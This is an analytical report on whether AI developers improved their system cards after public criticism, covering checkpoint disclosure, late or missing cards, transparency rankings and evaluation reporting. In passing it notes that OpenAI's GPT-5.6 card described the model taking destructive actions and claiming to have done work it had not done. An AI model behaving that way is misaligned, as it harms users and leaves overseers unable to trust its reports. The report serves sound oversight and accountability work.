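Besides the hidden safeguards, Mowshowitz's June review criticized how Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was well short of the company's threshold for automating AI research. He described the assessment as "mostly a vibe check", because Anthropic no longer relied on its automated tests and depended largely on how useful its own staff found the model. He also saw a tension in Anthropic restricting Fable because it thought the model could speed up rivals' research, while judging the underlying model to be below the threshold for accelerating Anthropic's own.

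Neither objection led to an entry in the changelog, but by September the card included a new test called CoBench. In this test, a model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past moment and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic said that a model able to replace its research staff completely should score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic counted the result as further evidence that the model could not replace its researchers.

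The new test addresses much of Mowshowitz's earlier complaint, since outsiders can now judge the conclusion against a number. But Anthropic didn't link the test to the complaint, and it had a strong reason of its own to build a new one because many of its old tests had become too easy. It had also introduced CoBench before the card, in its August risk report. Anthropic might well have made the same change without the criticism.

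The difference in speed makes sense, because in June Anthropic already had a visible fallback for other subjects and could extend it to AI research within days, while designing a new test takes longer. Technical criticism also rarely threatens a company's sales the way a public row over sabotage can. If outside scrutiny improves the evidence in system cards, the improvement will often appear a card or two later, when it is harder to trace to the criticism.

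### The complaint about OpenAI's o1 card

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in December 2024. In a review called *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz complained that the card's results did not describe the model customers were using.

Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and often keep training it until shortly before release. Late training can make the model more capable or alter what it refuses to do. Testing an earlier checkpoint may be unavoidable if an evaluation takes weeks, but readers need to know, or they may credit the released model with a different version's safety result.

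Later in December, OpenAI posted a version of the o1 card that listed two checkpoints, a nearly final one and the one released on 5 December. Outside testers and the staff who assessed dangerous capabilities had used the nearly final one. OpenAI considered the later changes small enough for their results to remain valid.

OpenAI went further in its card for a smaller model, o3-mini, at the end of January 2025. It again named a nearly final checkpoint and the launched one, but this time it used the earlier one only for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and for two persuasion studies with human participants. All other results came from the launched model.

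The change followed the criticism and matched it well, because OpenAI identified the versions and ran more of its tests on the one it released. However, the o3-mini card did not credit any critic, and OpenAI may have tested more simply because the model was smaller and quicker to test, or because the launch was less hurried. The case therefore gives the responsive account moderate support. It is weaker evidence that criticism caused a change than the Fable 5 reversal, but it bears more directly on how developers write cards.

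Even when a card names the version tested, readers may have to trust the developer that the results apply to the final model. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic stated that some of its biology tests had used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had not directly compared that version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

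### What the changelog records

The Fable 5 changelog has ten main entries, seven from 11 June and three from 25 June. They fall into these groups:

| Type of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, formatting or links | 3 | American spelling throughout; a broken link |
| Factual corrections | 5 | Wrong model name on charts; wrong description of a test's grading |
| Credit to a contributor | 1 | The Center for AI Safety's part in a virology test |
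| The disputed safeguard | 1 | Four changes listed beneath it |

Only one entry in ten is clearly a response to outside criticism, and it does not mention the criticism. The true number could be higher, since Anthropic doesn't say who spotted the errors. The most important correction came on 25 June. Until then, the card's summary gave the risk from misalignment as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Mowshowitz had told readers in his review earlier that month that the correct label was still "very low". He or another reader may have alerted the company, or an employee may have noticed the discrepancy.

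One changelog is too small a sample to show how often developers revise cards in response to readers. The September card for Fable 5.1 was published without one, so it offers no comparison. A changelog can also reveal little about why a change was made. A reader who had missed the news that week would take the Fable 5 entry on the safeguard for a routine product update.

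## Whether cards are published by the day of release

Readers could object to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 within an hour because Anthropic published the card with the model. Users of several earlier models had to wait weeks for a card, and OpenAI decided not to publish one at all for one model. A late card is little help to a business deciding whether to build on a model, or to a researcher who wants to warn people about it. Lateness is also easier to check than most faults in a card, since it usually only requires comparing two dates.

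### Late and missing cards in 2024 and 2025

The table covers five releases that drew complaints. Each release date is the first day the public could use the model, even as a preview.

| Model | Developer | First public access | First card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
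| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | 42 at most |

OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a brief statement of the model's risk ratings and promised to publish a card later. The card came out after people had been using the model for text and images for 12 weeks. Much of it concerned speech, and it was roughly on time for the new voice mode, which OpenAI had begun giving to some subscribers nine days earlier.

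OpenAI first released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the system card when it extended the tool to cheaper plans. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* criticized OpenAI for launching the tool without a card, but acknowledged that OpenAI had given the article's writer some information about the safety tests.

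Gemini 2.5 Pro caused a bigger dispute because Google was advertising it as the leader on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025) gathered the complaints in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that companies had voluntarily committed to publishing these reports, first to the Biden administration in 2023 and then under a G7 code of conduct. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker planned to look into safety later. Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

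The card appeared two weeks later. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google DeepMind promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. The fuller report came out on 27 June, 94 days after the public first had access to the model, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025).

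xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a system card, as Willison (2025) noted within days. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not respond when Nolan asked whether a card existed. Marks worked for a competitor and Hendrycks for xAI, so neither was neutral, but a card would have shown what xAI tested and what it found.

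Grok 4 also had problems that buyers would have wanted to know about. Users found that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI explained this only after they noticed. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue entry for the model, reports that Microsoft's tests found it less aligned than the other models the company offered in the same way.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, so the company may have posted an earlier version.

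### The British lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of "a troubling breach of trust" over Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, published the letter. The lawmakers based their accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google and other developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

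PauseAI's background paper *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* concentrates on two of these promises: to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain whether governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. PauseAI accused Google of breaking only the spirit of the first, because Google said it had tested the model in advance and the wording PauseAI quotes sets no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI had a stronger case on the second, because Google left outside testing out of the April card, then added a mention of "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them.

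Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. They also wanted it to publish safety reports on a set timeline, name the agencies and other testers involved in each release, and give the dates of their work.

Google replied in a press statement that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments. It did not accept any of the lawmakers' three requests in the statement, but it did say that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers, which it had declined to tell Fortune in April. This gave the lawmakers part of what they wanted, though not in the card itself.

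### "Experimental", "preview" and "not a frontier model"

Google's main excuse for the delay was that the model was "experimental". According to PauseAI's timeline, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a card for this reason. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, says that Google generally did not publish cards for experimental models, and that this set it apart from its rivals.

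Developers have some reason to wait, since they may still be changing an experimental model, and the complaint about OpenAI's o1 card showed that readers also object to results from a version they aren't using. But the risk to the public depends on who can use a model, and anyone could use this one for free. PauseAI considered the later "preview" version essentially the same model. If a company can postpone its card by choosing a label, a promise to report on deployed models does little to constrain it, which is why the lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment.

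OpenAI made a different argument about GPT-4.1. It said the model needed no card because it was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. That argument fits the 2023 White House commitments, which covered only major releases more powerful than the best existing models. However, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1, so it was comparing the model with systems the public did not yet have. A model can also be risky without being the most capable one available, particularly if many people use it.

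Neither Google nor OpenAI has used these labels as a reason to withhold a card for any of the 2026 releases listed below. Google had already changed its practice by late 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that the company tested "Gemini 3 Pro Preview" for severe risks and reported the results in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A footnote to Google's online list of cards still reflects the old exemption, noting that the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

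When OpenAI changed the versions of GPT-5.6 that run in ChatGPT in August 2026, it published a new card the same day, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), even though the models already had a card. OpenAI could easily have skipped the new card under the reasoning it applied to GPT-4.1.

### Release and card dates since August 2025

The next table covers major releases, whether or not anyone complained about them. Where the exact dates are uncertain, it gives the longest possible delay.

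| Model | Developer | First public access | First card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 August 2025 | By 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | 18 at most |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
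| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 19 May 2026 | By 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 (general release) | July 2026 | Probably 0 |
| GPT-5.6, August versions | OpenAI | 6 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 |
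| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Week of 31 August 2026 | By 2 September 2026 | 2 at most |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Week of 31 August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Week of 31 August 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 10 at most |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | 2 at most |

The Google dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when the company last updated each card. If Google last updated a card on the model's release date, the first version was out by that day. The list is less useful for Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google last updated on 13 October 2026, because the first version may have come out long before then.

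Some of the other dates are based on when readers were discussing the cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) included the GPT-6 Astra card in a comparison on 10 September, and Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card came out on 11 November.

Meta's timing is harder to judge. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online set of trading cards based on developers' documents, includes three Meta models from August and September 2026 but gives only the month for each.

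Grok 4.5 is the one clear case of a late card in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July by SpaceXAI, xAI's name since it became part of SpaceX. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained that the company had provided no card and no safety results, so customers could not know how the model might fail when running unsupervised. Park contrasted this with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which described that model taking destructive actions and claiming to have done work it hadn't.

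SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the launch, and the card's introduction gives no reason for the delay. The company may also have been late with Grok 4.20 in the spring, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the model was already available in the company's apps.

### Did Gemini 3.5 lack a card?

Google still had a reputation for missing cards in 2026. When Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) said that Google had not published a system card or committed to a date for one. A similar complaint in July was that Gemini 3.5 had no report comparable to those of its rivals.

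Google's list dates the card to 19 May, the day of the launch, so Handy AI was wrong about the day as a whole, though Google may have posted the card after the newsletter's author looked. The author also criticized Google for not giving the model's classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy, not Google's.

The July complaint is fairer if "comparable" refers to the quality of the report. Gemini 3.5 Pro might have warranted a full report, but The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* confirms that Google had still not released it that summer. Only Flash needed a card, and Google gave it a short one that relied heavily on earlier cards.

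### Which developers became more punctual

The two tables exaggerate the improvement because the first contains only releases that drew complaints, while the second also includes releases that drew none. Companies published many cards on time before August 2025. Reed and colleagues date OpenAI's report on o3 to 16 April 2025 and Anthropic's on Claude 4 to 22 May, the same days the companies released those models. OpenAI published the o3 card in the same week that it released GPT-4.1 without one.

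Google improved most clearly, from a delay of 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI was always able to publish on time but did so inconsistently, and it now seems to do so routinely. Anthropic had no comparable delay. xAI has improved since Grok 4 but remains erratic. It published cards promptly for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.6 but late for Grok 4.5.

Google's change fits fairly well with the view that companies respond to outside criticism. In April 2025 critics asked for cards to be published at release, and on 1 August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a card. The lawmakers' letter came four weeks later, so it can't have started the change, although it may have helped make it permanent.

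Google has not credited its critics, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it includes more information than previous cards to help developers who build on Google's models. Google may also have found it easier to publish on time once it had a template and staff who had produced several cards.

California's SB 53 does not explain the earliest improvement, because it became law only at the end of September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. It could have influenced the November cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, because both companies knew by then that the duty was coming. But SpaceXAI was late with the Grok 4.5 card six months after the duty took effect, even though it had stated in its safety framework, xAI (2025), that the framework complied with the law.

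### Prompt cards with little in them

A developer can meet a demand to publish on time with a card that tells readers little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data, known limitations, acceptable use and safety policies. Google reports its automated safety results only as differences from that older model. Unsafe text responses, for example, fell by 3.9 percentage points, but readers can't tell from the card how common they still are.

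Google also relied on an older model for its conclusion about severe risks. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and found it below every threshold in its safety framework, and it judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in those areas. It used the model's place in a series to justify a brief card, as it had once used a label to justify publishing none. Relying on the older model's results is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests if the new model really is weaker. But Flash beat 3.1 Pro on several tests of how well a model works independently, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, where it scored 76.2% against 70.3%. Google acknowledged that Flash "excels at agents and coding" and ran further cybersecurity tests, but it published only the conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

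Meta had the same problem earlier. Critics of its Llama 4 card in April 2025 complained that it was short and vague, and Nolan thought it was about as limited as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI published its August card for GPT-5.6 promptly and still included unwelcome results. It introduced tests of how the models treat users under 18, and reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said it had seen no such decline when it tried the model with real users, and would investigate the difference.

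SpaceXAI's summer cards are much more detailed than its earlier ones, but the company says they are mainly meant to describe what the models can do. The Grok 4.5 card opens with chapters on coding and office work and doesn't cover cybersecurity until page 14. SpaceXAI also promised in the introduction that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". It wrote this five weeks after Anthropic announced its hidden safeguard for Fable 5, so it was very likely promoting its model by contrast with Anthropic's. Criticism of Anthropic's card had apparently given SpaceXAI a selling point for its own.

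SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) by the day of release but revised it five days later. According to the card's changelog, the revision corrected results on four tests, including one on hacking and one on self-harm. The changelog does not include the original figures.

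## Company transparency scores before and after public ranking

Publication dates can't show whether developers disclose more than they used to, because a card can be published on time and contain almost no information. Two ranking projects try to measure disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies three times since October 2023, and the AI Safety Index has graded them four times since November 2024. If public ranking makes companies more open, their scores should rise from one edition to the next.

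### How the transparency index works

The transparency index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, about a company's flagship foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on). In the first version, 32 indicators covered what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and data labelers' working conditions. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 35 covered its distribution and use.

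For the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton searched the internet for what ten companies had already made public. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent the scores to the companies, which had two weeks to contest them, and encouraged public replies.

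The method has changed since then:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 altered, 55 new |
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

### Why scores rose in 2024

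The first interval is the better test of scrutiny because the researchers kept the same indicators and the same standard for awarding a point. The one major change, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), was that they asked companies to report on every indicator, and 14 of the 19 they approached agreed. After seeing their initial scores, the companies disputed individual points for several weeks by email and video call, and sometimes published more information to earn them.

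New disclosure accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The team recorded which information was new to the public and found that the average company published something new on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points, the average would have been about 44. Some of the remaining rise could be because companies know their own documents better than outsiders do.

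The set of companies also changed, but all eight that appeared in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75. The researchers scored it on the same model both times, so a new release can't explain the difference. During the process, AI21 Labs also published its first card for that model, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI significantly changed their model cards. This is direct evidence that outside scoring can change a card, although none of the three is among the frontier developers whose cards attract the most criticism.

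The researchers also scored OpenAI on the same model both times, and its score rose by one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

It is less clear that the earlier ranking caused the improvement. Bommasani and colleagues compared the eight returning companies with six that they had never scored before. They modeled this comparison on Raji and Buolamwini's study of face-recognition software, which found that companies named in an earlier audit had reduced their errors while newly audited companies still had large ones. In the transparency index, however, the newcomers averaged 57.5, only about one point less than the returning companies.

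The simplest explanation is that companies disclosed more because researchers asked them precise questions and planned to publish the answers, though the newcomers could also have prepared by reading the 2023 results. The SEC's public comment letters work similarly. Some companies told the researchers they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were, so the ranking was not the only source of pressure.

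Companies could sometimes earn a point without disclosing much. The team usually rounded half-points up, and it gave some points to companies for stating that they did not share something. Scores for the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies said they used no outside workers. Companies also preferred the easier indicators. Twelve of the 14 companies described their model's risks, but only five had evaluated it for unintentional harm and four for deliberate misuse.

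### Why the 2025 fall is harder to interpret

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the lower 2025 scores as a decline in transparency. That may be partly right, but the drop in the average score is poor evidence for it because the researchers had rewritten most of the test.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the old indicators had rewarded some useless answers. A company could earn a point by listing "text generation" among its model's capabilities. The new indicators required it to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it had to release the code and prompts. The team relaxed a few other requirements. For example, a company that rented its computers could earn a point on energy use by saying that it lacked the figures and naming the supplier that had them.

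According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers compiled reports for six companies themselves, with help from an AI agent, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies wrote. Part of the gap arises because outsiders can't find information that a company has never published, such as an organization chart.

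Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the overall drop therefore came from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

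Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the developers that matter most for system cards, did worse than the rest. They averaged 44.5 in 2023, 51.8 in 2024 and 38.3 in 2025. They gained much less than AI21 Labs and Amazon when the index's researchers first asked for reports. The tougher indicators may explain much of the later decline, but IBM gained 31 points under the same indicators. IBM copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost everywhere, which suggests that it was writing to score well.

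The 2025 edition contains a better measure of what scrutiny can do. After companies saw their initial scores, they clarified, corrected or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points within a couple of months, under the same set of indicators. Some of the increase came from correcting things the researchers had missed, not from new disclosure.

### Information that companies stopped publishing

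Wan and colleagues also compared what individual companies had written in different years, which avoids the problem of changing averages. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training in 2024, but none of these in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta reported using 16,000 chips to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours without the number of chips. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 also listed the categories of harmful behaviour the company considered, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

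One of the losses was in how OpenAI's system cards cover enforcement. The GPT-4 card described how automated classifiers and human reviewers looked for misuse, and how OpenAI warned, suspended or banned people who repeatedly broke the rules. The o3 card has little on enforcement beyond a remark that the model can refuse to use the image generator. OpenAI wrote its own report for the 2025 index, so it could have directed the researchers to a fuller account elsewhere.

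Readers of the later card clearly learned less about enforcement, but this doesn't establish the defensive account. Wan and colleagues cite no criticism of the GPT-4 passage that might have led OpenAI to drop it. They link such losses to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, and companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Companies would have these reasons to disclose less even if nobody read the cards closely.

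Companies have become more willing to acknowledge what they withhold. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google on 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that computing power figures would help competitors or attackers work out how it had built a model. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. An open refusal is more useful than silence because readers at least know about the gap, but Anthropic's repeated sentence is boilerplate.

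### Why large developers stay in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. In 2025 their transparency scores ranged from 31 to 46, placing them between fourth and ninth of 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

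The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM mentions trust and governance in its advertising. A business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks and may want to know about its training data and safety tests. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use can do much less with that information, so a company with many such customers gains less by providing it.

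The explanation is plausible, but the similar scores are weak evidence for it. These companies have similar reasons for secrecy about data and computing, and they can all afford staff to write the usage policies that earn points elsewhere, so their scores could be similar even if they never thought about the ranking. Fear of a low score also did not stop Meta from losing 29 points or xAI from tying with Midjourney for last place with 14.

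If Wan and colleagues are right, ranking has a limited effect on companies that already look respectable. A developer might add to its system card only what its main competitors report.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Institute staff gather evidence from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. Independent experts, seven in the latest edition, then grade companies in the areas they know best. Each expert decides how much each indicator should count, and the institute averages their grades.

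The Future of Life Institute published editions of its AI Safety Index in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, expanding its coverage from six companies to nine. The last two editions are the most comparable because the July 2026 edition kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two, neither in the areas most relevant here, risk assessment and information sharing. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It omits Mistral, which was new in 2026.

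| Company | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− | C | D |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | C− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D+ | D |

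Six of the eight companies received lower grades in each area, and only Meta improved in both. Repeated public grading evidently did not produce steady improvement, but the lower grades don't necessarily mean that the companies disclosed less. The experts are supposed to apply absolute standards, but they may reasonably expect more testing as models become more dangerous. A new member had also joined the panel, and with no fixed weights, grades could change if reviewers' priorities did.

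The reviewers' comments on risk assessment mostly concern what companies did. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Clearer descriptions of testing in a card would not resolve either complaint. The reviewers did comment on reporting in one case, placing Google DeepMind slightly behind OpenAI and Anthropic because its model cards were less detailed.

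Companies can also improve their grade by answering the institute's survey, which is one of the information-sharing indicators. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the participation of five leading companies as a win for transparency. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition, and this probably contributed to its fall from C to D. Meta's improvement may have an internal cause, because reviewers noticed that its attitude to risk changed after a change of leadership.

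The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic published the Fable 5 card. The July grades therefore cannot reflect the dispute over hidden safeguards or any card published since.

### How much of the scores comes from system cards

Both projects score companies largely on things outside their system cards. The information-sharing grade, for instance, covers whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), how it lobbies on AI laws and whether it signed the EU code of practice. The risk-assessment grade is closer to the content of cards, especially the parts on dangerous-capability tests and on how openly a company explains its elicitation.

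In the 2025 transparency index, only ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with risks and the measures a developer takes against them. Counting those ten alone changes the order considerably:

| Company | Total score, out of 100 | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
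| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

OpenAI's overall score was less than half of Writer's, but OpenAI did better on the subjects a system card is supposed to cover. Google's low figure is consistent with the complaints about its Gemini 2.5 Pro card, since the researchers scored Gemini 2.5. The earlier editions did not use the same ten indicators, so it's impossible to tell from these figures whether any company improved. Measuring improvement would require a fixed standard for the cards themselves, such as the STREAM checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests.

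## Whether later cards explain their evidence better

Readers can't judge a biology test score in a system card unless they also know how well experts do on the same questions, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, and what score would have alarmed the company. In the summer of 2025, outsiders asked for these details in two documents, a critical essay by Zach Stein-Perlman and a checklist called STREAM. Because both deal with the evidence in the cards themselves, they are a better standard for judging later cards than a company's overall transparency score.

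### Conclusions without reasons

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain how their published test results supported the reassuring conclusions they drew from them.

In its card for o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. On one of four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was reaching saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell strong models apart. On the other three, it matched or beat human experts. These scores suggest that o3 might already have been able to give novices meaningful help. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think otherwise, but it didn't give them.

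Google explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Google published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but it rarely said what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. It also stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger protections because it could not rule out dangerous abilities. AI Lab Watch pointed out that a model weaker than Opus 4 can still be dangerous. For one set of hacking tests, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on each of three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already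 got through two of them.

Stein-Perlman found some of the companies' conclusions plausible. Google's hacking scores, for instance, seemed low enough to support its claim. He mainly asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". He accepted that better elicitation and outside accountability would take more resources.

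### One attempt or several

According to the essay, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving its model one attempt at each task. Google later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

For example, if a model has a 15% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%. Google's score may not have been a plain success rate, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a reader needs to know the number of attempts.

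Whether a score from one attempt or from several is fairer depends on how people would use the model. A programmer can run a model several times and keep the version that works, so a single-attempt score understates how useful it is. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that such a model could probably be made much more reliable with little effort. Allowing several attempts is less realistic for advice on a laboratory experiment, where it may take weeks to find out whether an answer is right.

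AI Lab Watch gave other examples of testers getting very different results. Anthropic got 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, since companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that weak elicitation can badly distort a result, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

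### The STREAM checklist

Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints like these into a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies, and provided examples of good answers and a three-page template for developers to fill in.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

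- what threat the test is relevant to, what results would suggest or rule out danger, and an example question with an answer;
- the number and type of questions, and how the testers graded the answers;
- the version of the model, the safeguards switched on during testing, and the elicitation;
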